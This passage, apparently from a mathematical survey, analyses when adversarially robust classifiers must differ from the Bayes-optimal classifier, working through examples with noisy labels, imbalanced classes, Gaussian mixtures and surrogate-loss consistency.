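The restriction to linear classifiers applies to a second theorem in the same paper, which is about training. It covers support vector machines, which separate classes with a flat boundary, when c ≥ 4/√n and p ≤ 0.975. Minimising the ordinary training loss gives more than 99% standard accuracy but less than 1% robust accuracy, while minimising the adversarial loss makes both equal to p.

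The bound also identifies the robust optimum. The standard loss never exceeds the robust loss, so we can replace δ by Lᵣ(h) and get

1 − Lᵣ(h) ≤ p Lᵣ(h) / (1 − p)

which rearranges to Lᵣ(h) ≥ 1 − p. The classifier that looks only at the first feature attains this value for any r below 1, so it is robust-optimal. In fact it is robust-optimal from r = c onwards, since a shift of c already cancels the weak features, like the second coordinate in the earlier Gaussian example. The averaging classifier is right only half the time at that radius.

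The disagreement in this example depends on p being below 1. If the first feature were always right, a classifier that used it alone would minimise both losses. Tsipras and colleagues acknowledge that their example assumes that no classifier is both robust and very accurate, and they became more cautious about how widely this applies. In the abstract of the 2019 conference version, they wrote that a tension between robustness and standard accuracy "exists", but they changed this to "may exist" in a later revision without changing the theorem.

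They also looked for the mechanism in real images, using linear classifiers to tell handwritten fives from sevens. Ordinary training put weight even on pixels only weakly correlated with the label, while adversarial training gave no weight to pixels below a certain correlation. Ordinary training on the well-correlated pixels alone also produced a robust classifier, and adding weaker pixels raised its standard accuracy but lowered its robustness. These results fit the model well, but they cover only linear classifiers on these digits, and a more flexible classifier might still do well on both standard and adversarial loss.

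### What a learner can converge to

A learner is a procedure that takes a sample and returns a classifier. It is consistent for a loss if its classifiers' loss converges to the lowest possible value as the sample grows. Chowdhury and Urner conclude from the two-input example with r greater than d that no learner is consistent for both losses.

The possible outcomes are few enough to list. With equal weights, a classifier that gets both inputs right has a standard loss of 0 and a robust loss of 1. One that gets exactly one right has a standard loss of ½ and a robust loss of at least ½. One that gets neither right has 1 for both. In every case

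L₀(h) + Lᵣ(h) ≥ 1

while the lowest values, 0 and ½, add up to only ½. Whatever the learner returns, it exceeds the two minima by at least ½ in total, and this excess doesn't shrink with more data. Ten examples already contain both inputs with a probability of 99.8%, so the learner knows practically everything there is to know about the distribution. It still has to settle for one loss or the other.

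Since d can be as small as we like, such a distribution exists for every positive radius. So a learner that is consistent for the standard loss on all distributions can't be consistent for the robust loss on all of them, however small the radius.

For r between d/2 and d, a learner can be consistent for both losses, but being consistent for one doesn't make it consistent for the other. A nearest-neighbour rule, which gives each point the label of the closest training example, puts its boundary halfway between the two inputs. Its standard loss is 0, but its robust loss is 1, when the lowest possible is ½. A learner that minimises only the robust loss may return a constant classifier, whose standard loss is ½. To minimise both losses, a learner could first minimise the robust loss and then assign each training example's label to every point closer than d − r to it.

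## When keeping a decision boundary costs more than it saves

A classifier that gives two regions different labels usually makes fewer errors than one that gives both the same label. But every input within r of the boundary between them counts as a robust error, whatever its label. The number of these errors grows with r, while the number of errors the boundary prevents stays the same. Once the boundary adds more errors than it prevents, the robust-optimal classifier gives both regions the same label. If the labels are noisy, the boundary may prevent so few errors that this happens at a very small radius.

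### Two noisy halves

Suppose inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 1. The label is 1 with probability ½ − δ/2 to the left of 0 and ½ + δ/2 to the right. The labels are deterministic at δ = 1 and approach fair coin tosses as δ approaches 0.

The Bayes classifier has its threshold at 0 and a standard loss of ½ − δ/2. Inputs within r of the threshold make up a share r of the data. The classifier labels a fraction (1 + δ)/2 of them correctly, and the adversary turns all of these into errors. The robust loss is therefore

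½ − δ/2 + r(1 + δ)/2

A constant classifier has no boundary, and both of its losses are ½. Compared with it, the threshold saves δ/2 and costs r(1 + δ)/2. The two are equal at

r = δ / (1 + δ)

| δ | Bayes risk | Radius at which the boundary stops paying | Rise in standard loss if a constant classifier replaces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.333 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.45 | 0.091 | 0.05 |
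| 0.02 | 0.49 | 0.0196 | 0.01 |

The row for δ = 0.5 is the earlier example with η = ¼ and η = ¾, for which Frank also finds a threshold of ⅓. For small δ, the critical radius is close to δ. When the likelier label is right only 51% of the time, a radius of about 1% of the data's range is enough to remove the boundary. If each half had length ℓ instead of 1, the critical radius would be ℓδ/(1 + δ), so smaller regions lose their boundaries at smaller radii.

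To find a robust-optimal classifier in this example, it is enough to compare one threshold with one constant classifier. Frank proves that, for one-dimensional data with a density, any robust-optimal classifier can be replaced by one with the same robust loss whose switches are all more than 2r apart. The only switches worth considering here lie within r of 0, so no two of them can be more than 2r apart, and the classifier needs at most one. All thresholds from −r to r have the same robust loss, so any of them can be used in the comparison.

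### Nearly equal losses, different labels

In the last row of the table, dropping the boundary changes the label of half the inputs but raises the standard loss by only 0.01. Wherever a classifier h disagrees with the Bayes classifier, it adds |2η(x) − 1| to the probability of an error. Here that quantity is δ everywhere, so

L₀(h) − L₀* = δ × (share of the data on which h and the Bayes classifier disagree)

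When labels are noisy, two classifiers can both have nearly the same loss as the Bayes classifier and still disagree on a substantial share of inputs. This can't happen with deterministic labels, because the factor is then 1.

Chowdhury and Urner make this point in Observation 2, which qualifies their theorem about radii at which the margin rate is at most some tolerance τ. At such a radius, any robust-optimal classifier has a standard loss within τ of the Bayes risk, and the margin-canonical Bayes classifier has a robust loss within τ of the lowest possible. If the labels are deterministic, the two classifiers also disagree on at most a share τ of the data. Chowdhury and Urner observe that this last conclusion fails for noisy labels, where the two classifiers can disagree on half of the data.

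Their example has inputs spread evenly over two rectangles, each 1 wide and 2 high, side by side with a gap of 2 between them. In the upper half of each rectangle, η is ½ + δ/2, and in the lower half it is ½ − δ/2, with δ = τ. The Bayes boundary runs horizontally through the middle of both rectangles. A vertical boundary in the middle of the gap would add no robust loss for r up to 1, but it does not help predict the label, so a classifier that uses only this boundary has standard and robust losses of ½.

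On every vertical line through a rectangle, the problem is the same as in one dimension. When r exceeds δ/(1 + δ), even an adversary who can move inputs only up and down makes a single label the best choice on each line. Any robust-optimal classifier then disagrees with the Bayes classifier on half of each line, and therefore on half the data.

The paper gives a margin rate of 0.5r and a switch at δ/2, but neither figure matches the construction. The inputs within r of the horizontal boundary fill a strip of height 2r in rectangles of height 2, so the margin rate is r. The switch occurs at δ/(1 + δ), which for δ = 0.1 is 0.091 rather than 0.05.

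The correction narrows the claim, which as printed is that the classifiers disagree on half the data at every radius with a margin rate of at most τ. The theorem covers radii up to τ, but the disagreement begins only at τ/(1 + τ). For τ = 0.1, the classifiers therefore disagree only at radii between 0.091 and 0.1, and at smaller radii the Bayes classifier still minimises both losses. The general point still holds because δ need not equal τ. With τ = 0.1 and δ = 0.02, the disagreement extends from 0.0196 to 0.1, which is most of the range. A smaller δ can bring the start of the disagreement arbitrarily close to zero, but never to zero itself.

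How much this disagreement matters depends on what the classifier is for. At δ = 0.02, a classifier that always gives the same answer makes one more error per hundred cases, which is all that matters to someone who only counts errors. But its output gives no information about which label is likelier for a given input, so it is no use to someone who needs to know that.

### A small class inside a large one

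A boundary can also lose more robust accuracy than it saves because the class it protects is small. In Frank's earlier example, class 0 occupies only the interval from −¼ to ¼, with density 1/5, while class 1 has density 3/5 on either side. Class 0 therefore makes up only 0.1 of the data, and protecting any of it takes two boundaries.

The cheapest place for each boundary is a distance r inside the small class's interval, because the inputs it exposes then all come from the sparser class. Each boundary exposes a stretch of length 2r with density 1/5, so the two together cost 4r/5. Dropping both costs the whole small class, or 0.1. The costs are equal at

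r = 1/8

At this radius the two exposed stretches meet in the middle, so no point between the boundaries is robustly classified correctly. If the boundaries had stayed at −¼ and ¼, they would have added 8r/5 to the robust error, and removing them would have lowered that error for any r above 1/16.

From r = 1/8 onwards, the classifier that always answers 1 is robust-optimal, with a standard loss of 0.1. But until r reaches ¼, relabelling can recover some of this, as it did at r = 1/8. The inputs between −¼ + r and ¼ − r lie more than r from any input of class 1, so labelling them 0 leaves the robust loss at 0.1. The stretch has length ½ − 2r and density 1/5, so the accuracy recovered is

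(1 − 4r)/10

At r = 1/8 this is 0.05, and at r = 0.2 it is 0.02. Frank gives (2/5)(1 − 4r), which is four times as large. That can't be right, since at r = 1/8 it would give 0.2, twice the total mass of the small class.

After this relabelling, the standard loss is 0.1 − (1 − 4r)/10 = 2r/5. Below r = 1/8, the robust-optimal classifier's standard loss is also 2r/5, because it mislabels a stretch of length r at each end of the small class's interval. So with the better choice of robust-optimal classifier, the standard loss rises steadily through r = 1/8 and reaches 0.1 only at r = ¼. With the constant classifier, it jumps from 0.05 to 0.1 at r = 1/8.

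A little label noise can remove this option. In the first example with δ = 1, always answering 1 is robust-optimal for r above ½, and its standard loss is ½. For r between ½ and 1, relabelling the inputs from −1 to −r as 0 lowers the standard loss to r/2 without raising the robust loss. With δ = 0.99, one label in 200 differs from the likelier one. Class-1 inputs then occur everywhere on the left, so relabelling any part of that side as 0 raises the robust loss. Apart from changes that affect no data, only the constant classifiers remain robust-optimal.

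The relabelled classifier is still nearly robust-optimal. At r = 0.6, its robust loss is 0.5025, compared with 0.5 for the constant classifier, and its standard loss is 0.302, compared with 0.5. Choosing the constant classifier to minimise robust loss exactly would therefore lower standard accuracy by about 20 percentage points and raise robust accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Results about exact minimisers can make the conflict look worse than it is for someone who would accept a slightly higher robust loss.

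### Labels that can change freely

Frank gives a general definition of the stretches that one can relabel without losing robust optimality. A set of points D is degenerate for a robust-optimal classifier h if every classifier that agrees with h outside D is also robust-optimal. This makes the earlier notion of uniqueness precise. The robust-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy if any two robust-optimal classifiers disagree only on a degenerate set.

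On a line, a region of length at most 2r is always degenerate if the data have a density. Suppose a robust-optimal classifier labels such a region 0 and both sides of it 1. Every point in the region is within r of one of its ends, so the adversary can push any class-0 input there across the boundary. Relabelling all or part of the region as 1 therefore cannot increase the robust loss on class 0, and it cannot increase the loss on class 1 either. The total robust loss was already as low as possible, so it stays the same.

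Frank proves that a degenerate interval inside the data is never longer than 2r. If the data fill an interval and η is never exactly 0 or 1, no degenerate set contains a positive share of the data. This is why the classifier in the noisy version of the last example could not be corrected without increasing its robust error.

For data with a density, a simple test for uniqueness is whether every robust-optimal classifier loses the same amount of class 0 to the adversary. Their total losses are equal, so if they lose the same amount of class 0, they also lose the same amount of class 1. The example with the small class passes for r between 1/8 and 1/4, because every robust-optimal classifier loses all of class 0 and none of class 1.

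The noisy halves fail this condition. At δ = 0.5 and r = 0.2, thresholds at −0.2 and 0.2 both have the lowest robust loss, 0.4. Inputs with label 0 contribute 0.275 of that loss when the threshold is −0.2 and 0.125 when it is 0.2, and inputs with label 1 contribute the rest. The interval between the thresholds is not degenerate either. A classifier that outputs 1 on (−0.2, 0) and 0 on (0, 0.2), and agrees with both threshold classifiers elsewhere, has three boundaries and a robust loss of 0.55.

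In that example, the best robust classifier is not unique at any positive radius. Above the critical radius, the two constant classifiers are tied, and each misclassifies a different class. More often, when one class is more common than the other, uniqueness fails only at a few radii, such as the one where a boundary disappears. Frank illustrates this with inputs between −1 and 1 whose densities are (1 + x)/6 for class 0 and (1 − x)/3 for class 1, so class 1 makes up two thirds of the data. A classifier with one boundary is best up to r = √1.5 − 1, or about 0.225, and always answering 1 is best above that radius. At the critical radius, the two are tied with a robust loss of ⅓, but the standard loss is 0.224 for the classifier with a boundary and 0.333 for the constant one. A tiny increase in the radius can therefore lower standard accuracy by 11 percentage points.

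Losing a boundary is therefore different from moving one. *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training* (2026) proves that the robust-optimal boundary stays close to the Bayes boundary, at a distance controlled by r, if the class densities cross cleanly and the Bayes boundary is regular enough. This is reassuring at small radii, but a boundary where the densities cross cleanly can still disappear at larger ones. The densities of the two balanced Gaussian classes with means −1 and 1 cross cleanly at 0, and their boundary disappears at r = 1.

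Frank shows that if the data fill an interval on a line and η is never 0 or 1, the number of separate regions with each label cannot increase as the radius r grows. The number can stay the same, as it does for two Gaussian classes with the same mean, where the narrower one has the higher peak. In that case the robust-optimal classifier keeps both of its boundaries at every radius.

### What training with a convex loss can reach

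Uniqueness up to degeneracy also matters for the smoother substitutes that training minimises in place of the robust loss. Training usually produces a score f(x), and the classifier outputs 1 if the score is positive and 0 otherwise. An input with label 1 contributes φ(f(x)) to the substitute loss, and an input with label 0 contributes φ(−f(x)), where φ is a nonincreasing function such as the hinge loss, φ(t) = max(1 − t, 0). In adversarial training, each input contributes the largest value the adversary can cause by moving it by at most r.

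Many substitutes are convex, which causes trouble where the two labels are equally likely. With a score of t, the average contribution there is

½ φ(t) + ½ φ(−t)

and for a convex φ this is never less than φ(0). A score of zero is then as good as any other, and scores very close to zero are almost as good, whichever side they fall on. Without an adversary this is harmless, because either label is right half the time. With an adversary, an erratic pattern of labels creates boundaries.

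*Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* describes an extreme case in which both classes are equally common and spread evenly over the same ball of radius r. The classifier's score is 1/n everywhere except at the centre, where it is −1/n. The adversary can move any input to the centre or to a point just beside it, and so can make every input contribute φ(−1/n) to the substitute loss. As n grows, the substitute loss approaches φ(0), its lowest possible value, but the classifier's robust loss is 1 for every n. A constant classifier has a robust loss of ½.

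The example comes from *Towards Consistency in Adversarial Classification* (2022), as does the earlier result that no convex loss is consistent for robust loss on all distributions. A substitute loss is consistent if any sequence of scores that brings it down to its minimum also brings the robust loss down to its minimum. *The Adversarial Consistency of Surrogate Risks for Binary Classification* (2023) then showed that a loss is consistent on all distributions exactly when the average above is less than φ(0) for some t. A ramp that falls from 1 at t = 0 to 0 at t = ρ, and is flat on either side, meets this condition. The average is 1 at t = 0 but ½ at t = ρ, so scores near zero no longer come close to the minimum.

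*Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* proves that, on a given distribution with a density, a convex loss that is consistent for ordinary classification is also consistent for robust loss exactly when the robust-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The convex losses that are consistent for ordinary classification, such as the hinge loss, are those with a negative slope and no kink at zero.

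In the noisy halves example, the failure comes from a lack of uniqueness. At δ = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the adversary can move label-1 inputs from the right and label-0 inputs from the left into the strip between −0.2 and 0.2, making the two labels equally common throughout it. A convex substitute such as the hinge loss is then minimised by a score that is zero in the strip, positive to its right and negative to its left. Replacing the zero with 1/n or −1/n, in any pattern of signs, brings the loss arbitrarily close to that minimum as n grows. One such pattern gives the classifier with three boundaries, which has a robust loss of 0.55 even though 0.4 is possible.

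In the original data, η always differed from ½ by at least ¼. Such a gap helps learning in ordinary classification, but the adversary can create ties that the data did not contain. If η stays bounded away from ½ even under an optimal attack, *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* gives a stronger guarantee under mild conditions on φ: the excess robust loss is at most a constant times the excess substitute loss.

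When consistency fails, some sequence of scores approaches the minimum adversarial loss without approaching the minimum adversarial classification error, but a particular training algorithm may not follow that sequence. For many distributions, no such sequence exists. With the two balanced Gaussian classes, a convex loss is consistent for every r below half the distance between the means, the same range in which the best robust classifier still has a decision boundary. With equally common Gaussian classes that share a mean but differ in width, it is consistent at every radius.

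Even then, the guarantee covers only the robust loss. In the example with the small class, the robust-optimal classifier is unique up to degeneracy at r = 0.15, so training with a suitable convex loss can bring the robust loss down to 0.1. The resulting classifier's standard loss could be anywhere from 0.06 to 0.1, depending on how it labels the stretch where the choice of label doesn't affect the robust loss.

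## How unequal classes shift the boundary

When the best robust classifier at radius r has a boundary, that boundary usually differs from the Bayes boundary. Two equally common Gaussian classes with the same spread are an exception, because their mirror symmetry keeps the boundary midway between them. When one class is more common or more concentrated than the other, the boundary moves as r grows, and once it has moved, no classifier minimises both standard and robust loss.

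### Where the boundary settles

Take a classifier on a line that answers 0 to the left of a and 1 from a onwards. In terms of the scaled class densities p₀ and p₁ from the first section, its robust loss is

Lᵣ(a) = ∫ p₁(x) dx over x < a + r, plus ∫ p₀(x) dx over x > a − r

Its derivative with respect to a is p₁(a + r) − p₀(a − r). Setting this to zero gives the condition found earlier:

p₁(a + r) = p₀(a − r)

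The Bayes boundary z satisfies p₁(z) = p₀(z) instead. For small r we can replace both densities near z by straight lines with slopes s₁ and s₀. Solving the condition then gives

distance moved ≈ r · |s₁ + s₀| / |s₁ − s₀|

The sum s₁ + s₀ is the slope of the overall data density. The boundary moves toward lower density because every input within r of it is a robust error, and there are fewer such inputs where data are sparse. It moves by less than r if one class thins out at z while the other becomes denser, and by more than r if both thin out in the same direction.

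A zero derivative can also mark the worst position, as it does for the two balanced Gaussian classes with means −1 and 1 when r exceeds 1. At a minimum, the second derivative can't be negative:

p₁′(a + r) − p₀′(a − r) ≥ 0

If class 1 lies on the left of the boundary, the two classes swap roles in both conditions.

Frank turns these conditions into a procedure for finding the robust-optimal classifiers on a line. The procedure first lists every point that satisfies both conditions, separately for switches from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 0. It then forms every classifier whose switches come from these lists and lie more than 2r apart, including the two constant classifiers, and compares their robust losses. The conditions assume that the densities are continuous at a + r and a − r. Where a density jumps, the procedure must also list the points at distance r on either side of the jump, as in the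 earlier example with the small class.

### A small shift followed by a sudden loss

Frank's earlier example with sloping densities, p₀ = (1 + x)/6 and p₁ = (1 − x)/3 between −1 and 1, shows the procedure at work. Class 1 is the likelier class on the left, and the Bayes classifier switches from 1 to 0 where the densities cross, at 1/3. For a switch from 1 to 0 at b, the first condition is

(1 + b + r)/6 = (1 − b + r)/3

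and its solution is b = (1 + r)/3. A switch from 0 to 1 could only occur at (1 − r)/3, but that point fails the second condition. Three candidates remain. Always answering 0 has a robust loss of 2/3, always answering 1 has a robust loss of 1/3, and the classifier with a switch at b has a robust loss of (2/9)(1 + r)². The last of these is the lowest until r reaches the critical radius of √1.5 − 1, or about 0.225.

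Up to that radius, the boundary moves by only r/3. Compared with leaving the boundary at 1/3, this raises the standard loss by r²/36 and lowers the robust loss by the same amount. At r = 0.2, the boundary is at 0.4 and each loss changes by about 0.001. The standard loss rises only from 0.222 to 0.224 before jumping to 0.333 at the critical radius.

Almost all of the lost accuracy comes from the jump to the constant classifier, and accepting a slightly higher robust loss avoids it. At r = 0.23, keeping the boundary gives a robust loss of 0.336, compared with 0.333 for the constant classifier, but lowers standard loss by 0.11.

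### When both classes thin out together

A boundary can also move a long way without disappearing. Suppose two equally common classes both have a mean of 0, with a standard deviation of 1 for class 1 and 2 for class 0. Class 1 is more likely near 0 and class 0 farther out, so the Bayes classifier predicts class 1 between −1.36 and 1.36. Both densities fall beyond 1.36, so the boundary moves by more than r.

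Taking logarithms in the first condition turns it into a quadratic equation for the outer boundary b:

(b − r)²/2 − (b + r)²/8 = ln 2

The root that satisfies the second condition is

b = (1.25 r + √(r² + 1.04)) / 0.75

By symmetry, the other boundary is at −b. Frank compares the classifier that outputs 1 between −b and b with the two constant classifiers and the two that keep only one of the boundaries. Frank finds that the classifier with both boundaries has the lowest robust loss of the five at every radius.

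| r | Boundary at ± | Standard loss of the robust-optimal classifier | Its robust loss | Robust loss of the Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.36 | 0.339 | 0.339 | 0.339 |
| 0.25 | 1.82 | 0.353 | 0.408 | 0.423 |
| 0.5 | 2.35 | 0.389 | 0.455 | 0.519 |
| 1 | 3.57 | 0.463 | 0.494 | 0.741 |

At r = 0.5, the boundary has moved by 0.99, nearly twice the radius. The Bayes classifier's robust loss at that radius is 0.519, which is worse than a constant classifier's 0.5. A classifier with two boundaries can still beat the constant one, but only if its boundaries lie much farther out.

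As r grows, the classifier labels more of the data 1, and its standard loss approaches 0.5 continuously. The outer boundaries always remain useful, because far enough from the centre almost all inputs belong to the wide class, even after the adversary has moved them.

### A common class and a rare one

Dobriban and colleagues solve the case of two Gaussian classes with the same spread but different frequencies. Let the means be −m and m on a line, with a standard deviation of 1, and let class 1, at m, make up a share π of the data. Write q = ln((1 − π)/π) for the logarithm of the odds against class 1. Putting the two densities into the first condition and taking logarithms gives

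a = q / (2(m − r))

for any r below m. In more dimensions, m is the length of the mean vector and a is the position of a flat boundary along the line through the two means, provided that the adversary's moves have a straight-line length of at most r.

The adversary again has the same effect as moving each mean a distance r towards the other, which changes the Bayes threshold from q/(2m) to q/(2(m − r)). Multiplying q by 1/(1 − r/m) with the means unchanged would give the same threshold. With a 20% minority, the actual odds are 4 to 1, but the equivalent odds are 16 to 1 at r = m/2 and 256 to 1 at r = 3m/4.

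With m = 2 and a 20% minority, the figures are as follows.

| r | Threshold | Share of the minority mislabelled without an attack | Standard loss | Lowest robust loss | Robust loss of the Bayes classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 4.9% | 0.017 | 0.017 | 0.017 |
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 6.2% | 0.018 | 0.050 | 0.051 |
| 1 | 0.69 | 9.6% | 0.022 | 0.112 | 0.123 |
| 1.5 | 1.39 | 27.0% | 0.054 | 0.186 | 0.247 |
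| 1.8 | 3.47 | 92.9% | 0.186 | 0.200 | 0.346 |

Up to r = 1, which is half the distance from the midpoint to either mean, the conflict has little effect. Beyond that, the threshold shifts increasingly fast as r grows. It passes the minority class's mean at r = 1.65 and goes to infinity as r approaches 2, where always predicting the majority class becomes optimal. The standard loss rises continuously to 0.2, rather than jumping at r = m as it does with balanced classes.

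The shift adds errors in the minority class. At r = 1.5, the robust-optimal classifier mislabels more than a quarter of the minority's unperturbed inputs and only about 0.04% of the majority's. Readers can't see this difference from the overall standard loss of 0.054.

Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Long Tail*, propose countering the imbalance by training with a larger radius for the rare class and a smaller one for the common class. In a Gaussian model like this one, they show that suitable radii return the boundary to the midpoint, where both classes have the same error rate. In the example with m = 2, a radius of 0 for the majority and about 0.89 for the minority would return it there. The resulting classifier minimises neither the standard nor the robust loss on the original data. Its standard loss is 0.023, compared with the minimum of 0.017, but it mislabels only 2.3%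 of the minority.

They also tested the idea on image datasets with unequal classes, while gradually increasing the radius during training. On a version of CIFAR-100 in which the most common class has ten times as many images as the rarest, they added both changes to standard adversarial training. Robust accuracy on the rarer 80% of classes rose from 13.3% to 16.3%.

### The best attainable pairs of losses

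Thresholds between the Bayes threshold and the robust-optimal one trade standard accuracy against robust accuracy, and for Gaussian classes no classifier achieves a better tradeoff. Dobriban and colleagues prove this by starting from an arbitrary classifier on the line. They replace the region it labels 0 with a left half-line containing the same share of class 1, and the region it labels 1 with a right half-line containing the same share of class 0. This leaves the standard errors unchanged and cannot increase the robust errors, because among regions of equal probability, a half-line gains the least when the adversary extends it by r.

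The two half-lines must also cover the whole line, or some inputs would have no label. The Neyman–Pearson lemma ensures that they do. Among all regions with a given share of class 1, the left half-line contains the largest share of class 0. It therefore contains at least as much of class 0 as the region it replaced, so it must meet or overlap the other half-line. A threshold anywhere in the overlap gives a classifier at least as good as the original on both losses.

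To find the best pairs of losses, it is therefore enough to slide one threshold. Dobriban and colleagues plot the case m = 1, r = 0.5 with a 20% minority. The formulas give these values at the two ends of the curve and at one point between them:

| Threshold | Standard loss | Robust loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.69 (Bayes) | 0.112 | 0.208 |
| 1.00 | 0.118 | 0.192 |
| 1.39 (robust-optimal) | 0.137 | 0.186 |

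A threshold of 1 achieves three quarters of the possible reduction in robust loss with one quarter of the full increase in standard loss. Each loss is flat around its own minimum, so a small step from either minimum toward the other raises one loss slightly and lowers the other much more. Moving the threshold outside the range between the two minima increases both losses. Zhang and colleagues (2026) derive the same kind of curve for worst-case rates over broad families of distributions by limiting how far the standard loss may exceed the Bayes risk.

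### Three classes

The sudden loss returns with a third class, even with Gaussian data. One example has three Gaussian classes with means −2, 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1, where the outer two are equally common. Without an adversary, the Bayes classifier predicts the middle class on some interval once that class makes up more than about 6% of the data. The interval is very narrow at first and widens as the middle class becomes more common.

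Dobriban and colleagues derive formulas for classifiers that predict the middle class on one interval and the outer classes on either side. According to these formulas, the best such classifier at r = 0.5 does not predict the middle class at all until that class makes up about 38% of the data, when it is already the most common of the three. The width of the interval then jumps from zero to 2.4.

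If the interval assigned to the middle class is narrower than 2r, an attack can push every middle-class point out of it, and the interval only exposes more of the outer classes to attack. The interval must be wide enough for the gain in the middle class to outweigh the loss in the outer classes, so a small change in class frequencies can make the best robust classifier start or stop predicting a whole class. Dobriban and colleagues note that this jump does not occur in their two-class Gaussian problem. Frank's example with sloping densities shows that it can occur when the two classes have distributions of a different shape.

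### When the shift does little harm

Frank gives conditions under which a robust-optimal boundary stays within r of a Bayes boundary. Suppose the densities cross at z, and within a distance s of z, one never rises and the other never falls. If class 1 is on the right and r is at most s/2, then p₁(a + r) − p₀(a − r) is at most zero at a = z − r and at least zero at a = z + r. If the densities are continuous, this difference is zero somewhere in between, so a candidate boundary exists within r of z.

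For the Gaussian classes with m = 2 and a 20% minority, this argument applies up to r = 0.83. The actual shift is less than r until r = 1.65, but reaches 3.1 at r = 1.8. The classes with equal means do not meet the condition, because both densities are decreasing where they cross.

If the inputs are uniformly distributed over an interval, and η is continuous and equals ½ at only finitely many points, then some robust-optimal classifier has every boundary within r of a point where η = ½. If the labels are deterministic and the data have a continuous, positive density on an interval, then some robust-optimal classifier has every boundary within r of a true border between the classes.

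If the boundaries can be matched one to one in this way, the extra standard loss has a simple bound:

L₀(robust-optimal) − L₀* ≤ 4rMK

Here M is the number of intervals that each classifier labels 1, and K is the highest value of p₀ or p₁. There are at most 2M boundaries, each moves by at most r, and the inputs it passes over add at most |p₁ − p₀| to the error per unit of length. This difference can't exceed K, so the argument gives a smaller bound, 2rMK. Even this bound is loose, because p₁ and p₀ are nearly equal close to a Bayes boundary. In Frank's example with sloping densities, M = 1 and K = 2/3, so at r = 0.2 the bound is 0.27, while the true increase is 0.001.

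The matching is essential. The alternating pieces from the section on close classes have deterministic labels and evenly spread inputs, so some robust-optimal classifier has every boundary within r of a true border. When the pieces are r long, the constant classifier meets this condition because it has no boundaries, but it is wrong on half the data.

### Features that many pixels share

The shift can also become negligible because the same information appears in many parts of the input. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2021), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, study inputs with d coordinates that depend on only k hidden features. The hidden features are Gaussian, with means −μ and μ for the two classes, and a d × k matrix W maps them to the observed coordinates. A further function may then stretch each coordinate. If an adversary can make changes of straight-line length r, the Bayes classifier's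 robust loss approaches its standard loss as d grows, provided that

r / σ(W) → 0

where σ(W) is the smallest factor by which W stretches any direction in the space of hidden features.

Suppose that W stretches every direction by √(d/k), as it can when each coordinate has the same scale. An adversary who moves the input by r then moves the hidden features by at most r√(k/d). With 100 input coordinates for each hidden feature, a radius of 1 in the input space becomes a radius of 0.1 in the hidden space. If the hidden problem has m = 2 and a 20% minority class, this moves the threshold only from 0.347 to 0.365. A radius of 1 in the hidden space would move it to 0.693.

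The benefit comes from the stretching, not from having few hidden dimensions alone. Adding coordinates that are always zero also makes the data low-dimensional, but it leaves σ(W) and the conflict unchanged. The benefit also depends on how the adversary's changes are measured. If the adversary can change every coordinate by up to r, the condition becomes r√d / σ(W) → 0. With the stretching above, this ratio is r√k, so extra coordinates don't help.

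The result applies to the Bayes classifier, and other classifiers may still be fragile. Javanmard and Mehrabi prove that a classifier that uses only the first coordinate can keep a gap between its two losses no matter how large d becomes. They also prove that when W alone produces the coordinates, with no further function applied, adversarial training of a linear classifier closes the gap without using the hidden features, under the same condition on r and W.

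### A boundary that turns

In more than one dimension, the best standard and best robust classifiers can disagree even when the classes are equally common, if the spread of the classes differs between directions. The boundary then passes through the midpoint at every radius but rotates around it as the radius changes. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, uses this case to ask whether a network can learn the robust-optimal classifier for tasks not seen in training.

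Let the means be −μ and μ, and let coordinate i have variance vᵢ in both classes. The Bayes classifier adds up the coordinates with weights μᵢ/vᵢ, so it relies heavily on coordinates with little noise. For an adversary who can move inputs a straight-line distance of r, with r below the length of μ, the robust-optimal weights are

wᵢ = μᵢ / (vᵢ + τ)

where τ is the number for which τ times the length of w equals r. The adversary thus has the same effect on the weights as extra noise of variance τ in every coordinate. This matters most where the original noise was small. If all the variances are equal, every weight shrinks by the same factor and the boundary does not turn.

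When μ = (1, 0.5) and the variances are 1 and 0.1, the Bayes classifier gives the second coordinate five times the weight of the first. At r = 0.5, τ is about 0.42, and the best robust classifier gives the second coordinate only 1.37 times the weight of the first, which turns the boundary by 25 degrees. Switching from the Bayes classifier to the robust one raises the standard loss from 0.031 to 0.061 and lowers the robust loss from 0.306 to 0.221.

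Kumano's networks are linear transformers, a simplified form of the architecture behind language models. Each task is a randomly rotated copy of the same Gaussian problem. The network receives N labelled, unperturbed examples of a new task and must classify an input that an adversary has perturbed, without any change to its parameters. After adversarial training on T tasks, the gap between its robust loss and the lowest possible value shrinks like 1/√T + 1/N. The proof requires at least one layer for each distinct variance among the directions that help distinguish the classes.

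When there are at least two such variances, standard training leaves a fixed positive excess robust loss, even with unlimited tasks and examples. The network learns the Bayes classifier, whose direction does not minimize the robust loss. Kumano also proves that, under mild conditions, adversarial training lowers accuracy on unperturbed inputs, again even with unlimited data. Since the networks approach the best possible classifiers, a lack of data or model capacity cannot explain the difference.

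Kumano also trained ordinary nonlinear transformers with six layers to tell pairs of image classes apart. On Tiny ImageNet classes that were not in the training data, adversarial training raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8% and lowered standard accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0%. On Caltech-256, robust accuracy rose from 23.8% to 62.4%, while standard accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, a drop no larger than the variation between training runs. Nobody knows the best attainable losses for these images, so the drops could also come from imperfect training.

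## How the difference grows as the radius rises from zero

At r = 0, every classifier's standard and robust losses are equal, so the same classifiers minimise both. As r rises, how fast the best standard and robust classifiers separate depends on whether we compare their boundaries or their losses. The best robust classifier's boundary can move in proportion to r while its standard loss rises only in proportion to r². For data with many small regions, the lowest robust loss can rise faster than in proportion to r.

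### A bound from the margin rate

The margin rate at r is the share of inputs within r of the Bayes boundary. In the first threshold example, it is 2r. Chowdhury and Urner define it with the margin-canonical Bayes classifier, but their bound also holds with any other Bayes classifier.

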